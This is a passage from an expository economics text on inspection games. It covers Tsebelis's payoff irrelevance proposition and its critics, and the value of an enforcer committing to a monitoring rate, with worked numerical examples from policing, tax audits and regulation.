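Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, named this result the Payoff Irrelevance Proposition. In a mixed equilibrium, a change in one player's payoffs changes only the other player's behaviour. The heavier penalty also leaves the observer's average payoff at −4, because the observer gains 0.25 per agent from inspecting less and loses 0.25 per agent from catching fewer agents.

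### Tsebelis's case against deterrence theory

Tsebelis used the inspection game to argue that the economics of crime rests on a short-run effect. He accepted that heavier penalties reduce violations at first, but argued that the police then relax and violations return to their old level. He proved the same for rewards. If the government pays 4 to every agent who complies, violating and complying are equally good when 10 − 40q = 4, so q falls to 0.15 and v remains 0.20. Tsebelis concluded that sociologists who hoped to reduce crime through welfare policies were making the same mistake as economists who relied on punishment.

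The equilibrium is unique and passes the usual tests of stability for fully rational players, but his argument does not require drivers to be expert strategists. He argued that players reach roughly the same frequencies if each is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs, and the same ones if individuals switch to whatever currently gives them a higher payoff. He expected the same outcome if the police plan while the public reacts.

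Tsebelis extended the argument to regulated firms and to economic sanctions. Most scholars thought sanctions did not work, yet governments were increasingly using them. In his model, if the penalty outweighs what the target country gains by breaking a norm, the size of the penalty affects only how often the sanctioning country imposes it. If the gain outweighs the penalty, the target always breaks the norm.

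This model fits sanctions poorly because the punishing country usually sees what the target has done before it responds. With the payoffs of the running example, the equilibrium changes when the players move in turn, although Tsebelis claimed it stays the same. An observer who already knows of a violation prefers acting on it (−12) to ignoring it (−20). An agent who expects this would get −30 from violating and 0 from complying, so it complies. The mixed equilibrium requires the observer to choose without knowing what the agent has done.

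Tsebelis acknowledged that his evidence was indirect. A 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences had found the research insufficient to confirm that penalties deter crime. That finding is compatible with payoff irrelevance, but also with a deterrent effect that the studies measured badly. Tsebelis noted that legal systems tend to become stricter when crime rises, which could hide such an effect in the data.

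### Changing the observer's payoffs

To reduce violations, Tsebelis advised changing the observer's payoffs rather than the agent's. In the running example, either halving the cost of an inspection to 1 or doubling the value of a catch to 20 lowers the probability of violation, v, from 0.20 to 0.10, while the probability of inspection, q, stays at 0.25. Agents violate less because inspecting is now worthwhile for the observer at a lower rate of violation.

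He also suggested that managers who can set an organisation's rules would raise both rewards and penalties to save on monitoring. Whether this helps depends on whose costs the manager counts. The observer's payoff is −4 under either penalty, but a manager who bears the harm and pays for inspections, with no credit for catches, does slightly better under the heavier penalty, with −4.25 instead of −4.50.

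The effect of a reward also depends on who pays for it. If the observer must give 4 from its own budget to each agent whom it inspects and finds compliant, inspecting a compliant agent lowers its payoff by 6 instead of 2. Inspecting a violator still raises its payoff by 8, so the observer is indifferent when 8v = 6(1 − v), which gives a violation rate v of about 0.43. The reward would then more than double the violation rate, because it makes the observer less willing to inspect.

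Rewarding the observer for catches can increase violations if the observer can fix q in advance and agents respond to it. With the original payoffs, such an observer would set q at 0.25 or slightly above, and agents would comply. Now suppose a catch is worth 100. The observer can get every agent to violate by setting q just below 0.25. For each agent, it then loses 20 from the harm but gains about 0.25 × 98 = 24.5 from inspections, for a net payoff of 4.5, compared with −0.5 under full compliance. In the simultaneous game, the same reward would cut violations to 2 percent. The increase depends on the observer moving first, since an observer who cannot influence agents cannot deliberately keep violations high. In this example, it also requires a reward above 80.

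### Where the error lies

Tsebelis blamed decision theory for the mistaken prediction about penalties, but an agent in the inspection game can still use Savage's decision theory at q = 0.25 or any other fixed q, because the two sides randomise independently in his equilibrium. In that equilibrium, both players' expected-utility calculations are correct at the same time.

An analyst makes the error by raising f to 80 while leaving q at 0.25. Similarly, a shopper can take the price of bread as given, but someone forecasting the effect of a tax on bread must account for bakers changing the price. The Robinson Crusoe fallacy is a mistake about the effects of a policy, so an individual who takes q as given does not commit it. For example, a driver who learns that fines have doubled but patrols have not yet changed is right to slow down.

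Tsebelis also wrongly claimed that any two-player game without an equilibrium in definite choices has exactly one mixed equilibrium. This is true of the inspection game with two choices on each side, but it can fail in larger games. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose there are two tables for this game, each player must choose a table and a side of the coin at the same time, and both lose 10 if they choose different tables. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because at the same table one player always wants to turn the coin over, and at different tables each wants to join the other. But there is a mixed equilibrium at each table, in which both players go there and show heads half the time, and a third in which both choose table and coin at random.

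His proof solved a set of linear equations, which has one solution once the modeller knows which choices the players mix. Different sets of choices give different equations, and more than one set can produce an equilibrium. When a game has several equilibria, a change in payoffs might move the players from one to another. Payoff irrelevance neither rules out nor predicts such a move.

### Small and large changes in the penalty

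Hirshleifer and Rasmusen accepted the result for the simple game but argued that it holds only under narrow conditions. The two sides must choose at the same time, their options must be discrete, and the change in payoffs must be small. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen compared discrete options to a shop that sells apples only in lots of fifty. A customer who finds apples too expensive may still buy none after a price cut, but might have bought two or three if the shop sold them singly.

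Tsebelis replied in 1993 with a model in which even large changes in penalties did not change offenders' behaviour, and he attributed his critics' result to their non-linear payoffs. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, reconciled much of this disagreement. In his model, an individual chooses among several levels of spending on, for example, pollution control. The law sets a fine for each level below full compliance, and an agency that cannot commit to an inspection rate decides whether to inspect. He found that the fines determine which levels the individual randomises among, but the probability of each level depends only on the agency's costs and benefits.

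The running example illustrates this if the agent can also commit a half-size violation. The smaller violation gains the agent 5, and catching it is worth 4 to the observer. The legislature sets a separate fine for each size.

| Fine for half-size | Fine for full | q | What agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.50 | 50% half-size violations, the rest comply |
| 15 | 40 | 0.33 | 50% half-size violations, the rest comply |
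| 25 | 40 | 0.25 | 20% full violations, the rest comply |
| 25 | 80 | 0.20 | 50% half-size violations, the rest comply |

Raising the smaller fine from 10 to 15 changes only q, as Tsebelis would expect. Raising it to 25 makes half-size violations worse for agents than full ones, so they switch from frequent half-size violations to rarer full ones. If the legislature then raises the fine for a full violation from 40 to 45, agents do not change their behaviour, but once it passes 50 they switch back to half-size violations. A modeller can find these switching points by calculating q for the current mix and checking whether any unused option would be worth more to the agent.

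With some fines, neither the agent nor the observer randomises in equilibrium. If the fine for a half-size violation is 4, an agent who is certain to be inspected still gains 1 by committing it, and the observer gains 2 by inspecting. So every agent commits a half-size violation and pays the fine as if it were a fee. Doubling the fine to 8 restores a mixed equilibrium, with q at 0.625.

Payoff irrelevance also depends on the observer not profiting from the penalty. Franckx explicitly assumes that fines do not go to the agency. If the observer in the original two-choice game kept the fine, and got nothing else from a catch, r would equal f. The violation rate would then be 2/40 = 5 percent with a fine of 40 and 2/80 = 2.5 percent with a fine of 80. The heavier fine would now reduce violations, because it gives the observer a stronger reason to inspect.

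### More than two players

Tsebelis debated his model with two other political scientists in *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990). William Bianco argued that the model should let the game repeat, while Peter Ordeshook objected to relying on only two players and alleged that the analysis contained technical errors. In *Crime and Punishment: Further Reflections on the Counterintuitive Results of Mixed Equilibria Games*, Weissing and Ostrom (1991) agreed with Tsebelis that decision theory was the wrong basis for policy analysis. But they found that payoff irrelevance holds only in some games, depending on how a player's situation is linked to that of others in a similar position.

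Two drivers who use the same road show how such a link can matter. Each gains 10 by speeding, but the first faces a fine of 40 and the second a fine of 50. A patrol costs the police 4 and catches everyone who speeds, and each catch is worth 10 to them. The police are indifferent between patrolling and not patrolling when the two drivers' probabilities of speeding add up to 0.40. In equilibrium, they patrol with probability 0.25, which is enough to deter the second driver, and the first driver speeds with probability 0.40.

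If the first driver's fine rises to 80, a patrol probability of 0.125 is enough to deter that driver. The police now need only keep the second driver indifferent, so they patrol with probability 0.20. The first driver stops speeding, and the second speeds 40 percent of the time. The heavier fine deters the driver who faces it, contrary to payoff irrelevance, but the total number of violations does not change. A study comparing individual drivers would find a strong deterrent effect that does not exist for the road as a whole.

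When an offence needs two people, whether a heavier penalty reduces or increases offending can depend on which of them it falls on. In *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game*, Spengler (2012) analyses a game between a briber, an official who chooses whether to return the favour, and an inspector. When all three randomise, a heavier penalty on the official for returning the favour reduces completed corruption, but a heavier penalty on the briber increases it.

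The following numbers, chosen for illustration, satisfy Spengler's assumptions. A bribe costs 5, and the favour is worth 20 to the briber. The official gains 10 by granting the favour. The inspector gains 8 from an inspection that finds a completed exchange and 4 from one that finds only a bribe, but loses 2 from one that finds nothing.

| Fine on briber | Fine on official | Inspections | Bribes offered | Bribes returned with a favour | Completed corruption |
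|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 25% | 26.7% | 37.5% | 10.0% |
| 30 | 40 | 25% | 23.5% | 62.5% | 14.7% |
| 10 | 80 | 12.5% | 27.6% | 31.3% | 8.6% |

The inspection rate has to keep the official indifferent, so a heavier fine on the briber cannot change it. Instead, officials must return the favour more often to make bribery worth the extra risk. This makes inspections more rewarding, so bribes must become rarer to keep the inspector indifferent. However, bribes fall too little to offset the rise in returned favours. A heavier fine on the official lowers the inspection rate. Bribery then becomes less risky, so officials can return favours less often without making bribes unprofitable. Spengler concludes that the law should punish officials heavily for returning favours and bribers as lightly as possible.

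Other models give the observer more than one way to enforce the law. In *How policing incentives affect crime, measurement, and justice* (Adamson and Rentschler, 2025), civilians either produce or steal, and police divide their effort between patrolling and investigating. Thieves and officers both randomise over locations. Adamson and Rentschler use this to respond to Tsebelis's objection that economists treat police behaviour as a fixed probability.

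### Choosing how much to violate and how closely to look

A continuous model is often more realistic, because many violations vary in size and many observers can vary their effort. In the single-agent example with a continuous scale x, the agent's payoff was 10x − fqx², since larger violations are easier to detect. The agent's best response is x = 10/(2fq), or 1/(8q) when f = 40.

The observer now chooses q to maximise

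10qx² − 5q².

The first term is the value of a catch, 10, times the detection probability, qx². The second is the cost of monitoring, which rises faster as q increases. For example, the police might first use officers already on duty and then pay overtime. A small increase in q adds 10x² per unit to the expected value of catches and 10q per unit to the cost of monitoring. These are equal at q = x², which is the best response.

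Both conditions hold in equilibrium. Substituting q = x² into x = 1/(8q) gives x³ = 1/8, so x = 0.50 and q = 0.25. Neither side randomises, so the agent commits a half-size violation every time and the observer always monitors at the same intensity.

At f = 80, the agent's best response becomes x = 1/(16q), so x³ = 1/16, which gives x = 0.40 and q = 0.16. If q had stayed at 0.25, x would have fallen to 0.25. The penalty still deters the agent, but because the observer monitors less, the effect is about three fifths smaller than the single-agent model predicts.

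Cheaper monitoring also has a different effect in the continuous game. The table compares the two versions. Its last row halves k in the first and replaces 5q² with 2.5q² in the second.

| | Two choices each: v and q | Continuous choices: x and q |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.50 and 0.25 |
| Penalty doubled | 0.20 and 0.125 | 0.40 and 0.16 |
| Monitoring cost halved | 0.10 and 0.25 | 0.40 and 0.31 |

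With continuous choices, each side's behaviour depends on both sides' payoffs. In the two-choice game, the observer switches from never inspecting to always inspecting as v rises past 0.20, so any lasting fall in violations would end monitoring. In the continuous game, the observer responds to smaller violations by reducing q gradually, so agents can violate less without ending monitoring.

A higher penalty therefore deters less when the observer reacts more sharply to x. Here q is proportional to x², and doubling the penalty reduces x by 21 percent. If q did not respond to x, x would fall by 50 percent, as in the single-agent model. If q were proportional to the ninth power of x, x would fall by only 7 percent. A fixed q and payoff irrelevance are the two extremes, and most real observers probably lie between them. To predict the effect of a fine, a modeller needs to estimate how monitoring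 responds to violations as well as how agents respond to monitoring.

### What the probabilities can mean

A mixed strategy can describe deliberate randomising. Rasmusen gives the examples of the IRS, which audits some tax returns at random, and telephone companies that listen to a random sample of their operators' calls. Few drivers decide at random whether to speed, but the model only requires that their choices look random to the police.

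If the probabilities are instead shares of a population, a fifth of agents always violate and the rest always comply. Taken literally, this requires the number of agents to be a multiple of five, so this reading suits large populations better than small groups. The model also doesn't explain why exactly a fifth should violate, since violating and complying are equally good for every agent in equilibrium. Rasmusen points out that even a small departure from the equilibrium share would cause the observer to change its strategy. He suggests that personal characteristics outside the model could determine which agents violate.

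The economist John Harsanyi gave a third interpretation in 1973, in which each player knows its own payoffs but is unsure of the other's. Suppose agents' gains from violating are spread evenly between 9.5 and 10.5, and officers' inspection costs are spread evenly between 1.9 and 2.1. Each agent violates if its own gain exceeds the expected penalty, and each officer inspects if the expected value of a catch exceeds the officer's own cost. Nobody randomises, and almost everyone has a definite preference. Yet 19.5 percent of agents violate and 25.8 percent of officers inspect, close to the original game's equilibrium of 20 and 25 percent. The shares approach that equilibrium as the differences in gains and costs shrink.

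Tsebelis cited this interpretation in support of payoff irrelevance, but it supports him only if officers are nearly alike. With the costs above, doubling the penalty lowers violations from 19.5 to 19.3 percent. If officers' costs instead range from 0 to 4, with the same average of 2, doubling the penalty lowers violations from 10.4 to 5.2 percent. Some officers now have low enough costs to keep inspecting even when violations are rare, so monitoring falls less sharply as agents become more honest. The officers as a group behave much like the observer in the continuous game.

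### When to use this model

The simultaneous model is suitable when neither side sees the other's choice in time to react and nobody can hold the observer to an announced policy. The observer must also be able to adjust its monitoring within the period of interest. If a police force sets its patrol budget once a year, the single-agent model may better predict behaviour in the first month after fines rise, while the inspection game may better predict the following years. Tsebelis's practical test is whether inside information is valuable and people try to collect it, as drivers do when they warn each other about patrols. Where this happens, the mixed equilibrium is a likely candidate. The two-choice version is best for acts that people either commit or do not, such as riding without a ticket. For speeding or underreporting income, the continuous version is usually the better starting point.

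Inspection records can show that the model is wrong. In the two-choice equilibrium, a fraction k/r of inspections find a violation, so the average benefit of an inspection equals its cost. If inspections are worth much more than they cost and the observer still does not inspect more often, something such as a fixed number of staff is probably limiting q, and the modeller can treat q as an input.

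An observer that keeps inspecting at a loss has a motive that the model leaves out. Munich's ticket inspectors, who brought in about half of what they cost, may be an example. An operator that cared only about fines would have cut inspections until fare dodging rose enough for the fines to cover the cost. One that keeps the inspectors on may be counting the tickets that passengers buy because they expect an inspection. The simultaneous game doesn't count those sales as a benefit of inspecting, because the observer takes passengers' choices as given when deciding whether to inspect.

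## Modelling an observer who commits first

To count the tickets that Munich's passengers buy because they expect an inspection, a model has to let the inspection policy influence what passengers do. It does this by having the observer commit to a monitoring probability, q, which the observer announces before the agent acts and cannot revise afterwards. The announcement gives the rate of monitoring but not the targets. For example, drivers may know that police watch a quarter of the roads each night without knowing which quarter.

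### Solving the example again

The modeller works backwards from the agent's decision. Once the observer has fixed q, the agent faces the single-agent problem and violates if q is below 0.25. The observer can therefore determine whether the agent violates by choosing q.

If q is above 0.25, the agent complies and the observer loses only 2 per inspection, so its payoff is −2q. This is highest when q is just above 0.25, at about −0.50. If q is below 0.25, the agent violates. The observer loses 20 from the violation and gains a net 8 from each inspection, so its payoff is −20 + 8q, which is never better than −18. The observer therefore announces a q just above 0.25, and the agent complies.

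In the simultaneous game, the observer gets −4. The monitoring rate is almost the same in both games, but commitment removes the violations. The observer therefore avoids 4 in harm and loses 0.50 from catches it no longer makes, a net gain of 3.50.

Agents behave differently in the two games at almost the same q because the observer in the simultaneous game would stop inspecting if they all complied. A committed observer can't stop, so it can set q slightly above 0.25 and give every agent a definite reason to comply. Modellers usually assume that agents comply at exactly 0.25, since otherwise the observer would need the smallest number above 0.25, which doesn't exist.

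Commitment can also make monitoring worthwhile when an uncommitted observer would do none. If an inspection costs 12, which is more than a catch is worth, an uncommitted observer never inspects and gets −20. A committed observer inspects a quarter of agents, at an average cost of 3 per agent, and would do so as long as an inspection cost less than 80.

When the penalty doubles to 80, a committed observer can halve q to 0.125 and still keep full compliance, at an expected inspection cost of 0.25 instead of 0.50. In the simultaneous game, the heavier penalty changed neither the violation rate nor the observer's payoff.

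### Becker's model as a game with commitment

*Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) describes the literature that followed Becker as studying a game in which the enforcer is a Stackelberg leader, meaning that it moves first and the other player sees its choice. In the first stage, society sets the fine and the probability of punishment, knowing how agents will respond. The second stage is the single-agent model.

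Becker's case for high fines and rare monitoring holds in this game. Without commitment, raising the fine to 400 would still cut monitoring to a tenth, but 20 percent of agents would go on violating. Much of the dispute between Becker and Tsebelis is therefore about whether the police can commit to a plan. Tsebelis expected his equilibrium to survive if the police plan and the public reacts, but it does not survive a binding plan, which lowers v from 0.20 to 0.

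Models in Becker's tradition depend on commitment more than inspection games do. As Leshem and Tabbach point out, they usually assume that enforcement deters harm but cannot undo it. A catch then has no value in itself, so r is 0 and an uncommitted observer would never inspect. Inspection games usually assume that a catch prevents or repairs some of the harm, so the observer has a reason to inspect even without commitment.

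### Why the observer should announce a probability

An observer that could commit only to a definite choice would promise to inspect everyone, for a payoff of −2. Announcing a probability of inspection raises the payoff to −0.50, because inspecting everyone is more than enough to deter agents and the observer can inspect less often while still deterring them. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows more generally that, leaving aside games with certain kinds of ties, if the best commitment is a definite choice, that choice and the follower's best response form a Nash equilibrium. The inspection game has no equilibrium in definite choices, so its best commitment must be random.

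Moving first can hurt a leader who has to make a definite choice. In matching pennies, a player who announces "heads" loses, while one who announces a fair coin toss does no worse than if both players moved at once. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that when the leader in a two-player game can commit to a mixed strategy, its equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as in the simultaneous game. A leader can always announce the mixture it would have used anyway. The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator gives each player private advice.

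Von Stengel and Zamir also show that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. When there are several followers, they respond to each other as well as to the leader, so one announcement can lead to different outcomes. Suppose a tax office can audit 10 of 100 taxpayers and promises to pick them at random from those who refuse to pay. Refusing gains a taxpayer 10, and an audit costs 40. There is one equilibrium in which everyone pays and another in which everyone refuses. If everyone else pays, a lone refuser will certainly be audited, so paying is better. If everyone else refuses, a taxpayer who also refuses has a 10 percent chance of being audited and an expected penalty of only 4, so refusing is better.

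*Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (2021) considers a government that commits instead to an order in which it will audit those who do not comply. In the example, the first ten taxpayers on the list know that refusing means an audit, so they pay. The next ten can work this out and see that they would then be audited if they refused, so they pay too. The same reasoning applies down the whole list, and the office never uses its ten audits. The scheme does require taxpayers near the bottom to trust the reasoning of everyone above them.

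### When the observer prefers violations

Suppose violations do the observer no harm (h = 0) and it values only catches. Deterring agents still gives it a payoff of −0.50. If it announces a q just below 0.25 instead, every agent violates and the observer earns about 0.25 × 8 = 2. In the simultaneous game it would earn 0. The observer again benefits from committing first, but this time its commitment raises violations from 20 to 100 percent. For example, a town that depended on speeding fines and did not mind speeding would want patrols just rare enough for drivers to take the risk.

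In general, deterring agents gives the observer −kg/f, and letting them violate gives it −h + (r − k)g/f, provided that a catch is worth more than an inspection costs. Deterrence is better when

h > rg/f.

The cost of inspecting cancels out because the observer inspects at nearly the same rate either way. By deterring agents, the observer gives up catching a fraction g/f of them, with each catch worth r. In the running example this loss is 10 × 10/40 = 2.5, well below the harm of 20.

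Under this condition, the penalty also affects whether the observer chooses deterrence. If h is 2 and f is 40, the observer lets agents violate because h is below the right-hand side, which is 2.5. Doubling f to 80 lowers the right-hand side to 1.25, so the observer switches to deterrence and violations fall from 100 percent to none. The violation rate therefore depends on the penalty, contrary to payoff irrelevance.

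A larger reward for catches has the opposite effect, which is why the observer in the earlier example preferred violations when the reward was above 80. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) presents a result of this kind. If the observer keeps the fine and gains nothing else from a catch, r equals f and the condition becomes h > g. Such an observer deters only violations that harm it more than they benefit the agent, however large the fine.

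### The credibility problem

Once everyone complies, each inspection costs the observer 2 and finds nothing, so the observer would save 0.50 per agent by quietly skipping its inspections. Agents who foresee this will ignore the announcement, which returns both sides to the simultaneous game. The observer is therefore better off if it cannot change its mind.

An observer can commit by spending the money in advance. Leshem and Tabbach mention employment contracts that are costly to breach and irreversible investment in detection devices. When inspectors are on salary for the year, cancelling an inspection saves little. But a budget does not bind an observer who can move the staff to other work.

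The observer can also delegate to an inspector with different aims. If the inspector values a catch at 100 instead of 10, violations in the simultaneous game fall to 2 percent. The observer, who still values a catch at 10, then gets −0.85, most of the way from −4 to −0.50. This works only if the inspector cannot commit, because the higher reward would otherwise give the inspector a reason to encourage violations.

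Choosing what to reward is harder when there are many inspectors, because none of them alone has a noticeable effect on deterrence. *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing* (Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet, 2012) gives an example with a tax rate of 50 percent, a fine of half the hidden amount and enough staff to audit a tenth of firms. Half of the firms always report honestly. Auditors who try to recover as much money as possible concentrate on firms that report large amounts, while auditors who try to find as many cheats as possible give more attention to firms that report small ones. Although the tax office wants revenue, its total revenue is 3 percent higher when auditors try to find cheats, because their audits are closer to the pattern the office would choose if it could commit.

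Reputation can help an observer that faces many agents or the same agents repeatedly. An observer that breaks its promise gains 0.50 per agent once but, if agents never trust it again, loses 3.50 in every later round. This leaves it worse off even if it values each round at only a fifth of the one before. But agents must be able to tell that the observer broke its promise, which is difficult when the promise is a probability. With 1,000 agents, an inspection rate of 25 percent should produce about 250 inspections and almost never fewer than 200. With ten agents, an observer that keeps the same promise would inspect none of them about 6 percent of the time.

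A public draw deals with this difficulty. The observer publishes the rate, waits until agents have acted, and then draws case numbers in front of witnesses. Anyone can check that the draw was fair and later ask whether the inspections took place. Ahmadzadeh (2026) notes in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* that courts, too, have particular trouble verifying whether a promise that involves chance has been broken, and that political pressure can stop a regulator from keeping a promise that has become inefficient.

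### Who faces an audit, and who cheats

Economists have built audit models both with and without commitment. In these models the agent sends a report, such as a tax return, and the observer can make the chance of an audit depend on it. Suppose half the taxpayers have a high income and half have a low one. A high earner who reports a low income gains 10 and loses 40 if audited, and the tax office has the same costs and benefits as in the running example. The tax office never needs to audit a report of high income, since nobody overstates their income.

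With commitment, the office audits just over 25 percent of low reports, and every audited taxpayer is honest because no one cheats. Without commitment, it also audits 25 percent of low reports, but it is willing to do so only if a fifth of them are false, which requires a quarter of high earners to cheat. If four in ten high earners would never cheat, the rest cheat about 42 percent of the time, so a quarter of all high earners still cheat.

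The early models with commitment come from finance. In a 1979 model by Robert Townsend, which Ahmadzadeh summarises, an entrepreneur privately learns a project's income and reports it to an investor, who can pay to verify the report. The best contract resembles a debt in that the investor verifies only low reported incomes, just as a lender investigates a borrower only after a default. The entrepreneur reports truthfully, so the investor pays to verify low reports it already knows are true. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that random verification can be better when the entrepreneur is risk-averse.

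Random audits also allow the observer to reward agents whose reports prove true. In the running example, a reward of b for each inspected agent who complied would let a committed observer lower q to 10/(40 + b). But each inspection would then cost 2 + b, and the total cost would rise. Such rewards lower the total cost only if an inspection costs more than the penalty, so they make most sense when the law or the agent's poverty keeps penalties small.

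Di Porto and colleagues describe a 1987 result by Kim Border and Joel Sobel on which audit policy raises the most revenue when incomes can take many values. The tax office picks a threshold, audits reports below it just often enough to make lying unprofitable, and never audits reports at or above it. If the threshold is 60,000 euros, a firm that earns 40,000 reports the truth and may face an audit. A firm that earns 100,000 reports 60,000 and is never audited, so the office audits only honest firms and catches no cheats.

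Individual auditors would not keep to this policy for long. Those rewarded for the evasion they uncover would turn to the firms that report 60,000, and those with no reward would avoid the effort of auditing anyone. Models without commitment take this temptation into account. Michael Graetz, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde published one in 1986 with two levels of income and some taxpayers who are always honest, much like the example above. In another 1986 model, by Reinganum and Wilde, income can take any value in a range. An office that audits to recover money must expect the same return from every report it sometimes audits, so if every audit costs the same, everyone hides the same amount. The office audits lower reports more often, which stops taxpayers from hiding more. It can work out each taxpayer's true income from the report, but still needs an audit to collect the missing tax.

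Audit records should therefore look different under the two kinds of model. An office committed to the best policy finds little or nothing when it audits, and leaves alone some taxpayers who are obviously worth auditing. An uncommitted office finds enough evasion to justify the cost of its audits.

### Committing to consequences instead of inspections

A regulator might be able to commit to what it will do after an inspection but not to whether it will inspect, or the reverse. Ahmadzadeh compares these cases in a model of pollution control. A firm knows how clean its technology is, but the regulator does not. The regulator sets an emissions limit and can pay for an inspection that reveals the technology. There are no fines, and a firm that finds its limit too strict can shut down or leave, in which case both sides get nothing.

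A regulator that can commit to its whole policy in advance gives the cleanest firms a common limit without inspecting them. It inspects firms in the middle at random and rewards those that told the truth with a laxer limit. It sets no acceptable limit for the dirtiest firms, because regulating them is not worth the trouble.

If the regulator can commit only to the limits, its best policy no longer uses random inspections, but it can still make inspection credible. It commits to setting a limit so strict that the firm would refuse it if the firm's report calls for an inspection and none takes place. The regulator would gain nothing from a refusal, so it inspects.

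A regulator that can commit only to inspections does no better than one that can commit only to consequences, and may do worse. After an inspection it imposes whatever limit it then prefers, so it cannot promise to reward honesty. It also has to inspect some dirty firms it would rather exclude, because otherwise its refusal to accommodate the rest would not be believable. If no firms are worth excluding, the two kinds of partial commitment give the same result. These conclusions assume that inspections are perfectly accurate and that firms can walk away, which limits every punishment. Under those conditions, an observer that cannot guarantee its inspection rate may do nearly as well by committing to the consequences.

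### Letting the agent move first

Sometimes the observer can see that a violation has happened before it decides how hard to look for the culprit, as with a theft or an oil spill. In the running example, this is even better for the observer than commitment. As with sanctions, the agent complies if it expects the observer to act on any known violation. The observer then carries out no inspections and gets a payoff of 0, compared with −0.50 with commitment and −4 in the simultaneous game.

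Avenhaus and colleagues dismissed an agent who leads, because nobody can credibly announce a plan to break the law. Leshem and Tabbach reply that the agent can lead without announcing anything, because committing the offence is an irreversible move that the observer can see. They model an agent who chooses the scale of a violation and an observer who chooses a probability of detection, with higher probabilities costing more. A detected agent loses the gain and pays a sanction proportional to the scale. An observer who leads must commit to one level of investigation for violations of every size.

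The observer does better when either side moves first than when both choose simultaneously. If the observer moves first, it monitors more and the agent violates less, which leaves the agent worse off than under simultaneous choice. If the agent moves first, it also violates less, so that the observer will monitor less, and both are better off.

The best order of moves for the observer depends on the parameter values. The table compares an example from Leshem and Tabbach with the continuous version of the running example, in which the observer also bears a harm of 20x. This harm does not affect the observer's choice in the simultaneous game because the observer takes x as given there.

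| | Running example: scale, monitoring | Observer's payoff | Leshem and Tabbach: scale, detection | Observer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.50, 0.25 | −9.7 | 0.73, 0.40 | −0.56 |
| Observer first | 0.20, 0.62 | −5.7 | 0.44, 0.58 | −0.50 |
| Agent first | 0.40, 0.16 | −7.8 | 0.49, 0.30 | −0.41 |

The observer should commit first in the running example and wait in the other example. Leshem and Tabbach attribute such differences to how strongly each side responds to the other. Committing first is valuable if the agent responds strongly to monitoring, while waiting is valuable if the observer responds weakly to the violation, because the agent then has to reduce the violation a lot to get a noticeably lighter investigation.

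If a detected agent loses only the gain from the violation, an agent who moves second violates at full scale unless detection is certain. Committing then achieves nothing, so the observer should wait. If the observer's cost of detection rises linearly with its probability, the observer's best response is to investigate fully or not at all. An agent who moves first can then avoid investigation by staying just below the scale that triggers it, so the observer should commit. In an intermediate case, where the agent's gain is proportional to the scale of the violation and the observer's cost is proportional to the square of the probability of detection, the observer should commit if the sanction is more than a quarter of the gain.

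Leshem and Tabbach suggest that this explains tacit truces in which police go easy on a crime organisation that restrains itself. They also apply it to Mexico, where violence rose after President Felipe Calderón began a campaign against drug trafficking at the end of 2006. They read the campaign as the government moving from following to leading, which can increase offending in their model. But the model describes the scale of a single offender's violation, and violence could also have risen because rival groups fought over territory.

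The argument for waiting depends on the assumption that the observer can commit only to a single level of investigation. An observer that could commit to a full schedule, with more effort for larger offences, could announce exactly what it would do if it waited, so it could never gain by waiting. Leshem and Tabbach defend the assumption by arguing that an authority may be unable to write staff contracts that depend on the size of each offence.

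Private information is another reason not to commit. Henke (2016), in *Essays on Corruption and Enforcement*, asks why some auditors, such as the IRS, do not commit to an audit policy when they seem able to. He finds that an observer may do better without commitment if it receives a strong private signal about the agent before deciding whether to audit. Suppose that in the running example the observer receives a tip about 90 percent of violators and 2 percent of compliant agents, but cannot prove to outsiders that it did. Outsiders then could not check whether it kept a promise to inspect only after a tip. An uncommitted observer that sometimes acts on its tips faces a violation rate of 0.6 percent and gets a payoff of about −0.11, compared with −0.50 from committing to a uniform inspection rate.

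### Finding out whether an auditor is committed

Authorities rarely publish their audit rules, so Di Porto and colleagues devised a way to infer from audit records whether an authority is committed. Suppose auditors are free to choose their targets and want to find as many cheats as possible. If their audits catch cheating more often at restaurants than at garages, they will audit more restaurants, and restaurants will become more careful. This continues until an audit is equally likely to succeed in both trades. A committed authority can let the success rates differ, because it also cares about the firms its audits deter.

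The researcher therefore guesses which quantity the auditors are trying to maximise and checks whether its average is the same for every group of firms they audit. If the averages differ, the researcher can reject the combined assumption that the auditors are uncommitted and are trying to maximise that quantity, but cannot tell which part is wrong.

Di Porto and colleagues applied the test to the Italian social security institute, INPS, which checks whether firms have paid labour taxes. Of 474,645 inspections in 2000–2005, they used the 176,230 that INPS had started at its own discretion. Among firms that declared ten or fewer employees, industry and number of employees were weak predictors of whether an audit would find evasion. The amount of evasion did vary with firm size. These results fit uncommitted auditors who try to find cheats, but not ones who try to recover money. Success rates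 differed between regions, which the theory allows because an inspector in one region cannot switch to firms in another.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Industry and size explained only about 1 percent of the variation in audit success among small firms, but their combined effect was statistically significant. Audits succeeded 54 percent of the time for larger firms and 40 percent for small ones, a gap that auditors who had not committed to a policy in advance should have closed. An authority that commits to random audits could also produce equal success rates if firms in different industries happen to cheat equally often.

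Di Porto and colleagues then estimated that committing to a threshold policy of the Border and Sobel type would raise INPS's revenue by only about 5 percent, partly because INPS already collects more than 80 percent of the theoretical maximum. Their model can reconcile this high compliance with an audit rate of around 2 percent only if firms act as if being caught cost them more than six times the amount they hid. The actual fine was 33 percent. The 5 percent estimate therefore depends on a large cost of detection that the model does not explain.

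Zilberman reaches a much larger figure for nonfarm sole proprietors, calculating that the best audit policy would raise net revenue from them by at least 59 percent. The value of commitment depends on how much evasion there is to deter, so it is small when most firms are honest.

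## Modelling the observer through the agent's beliefs

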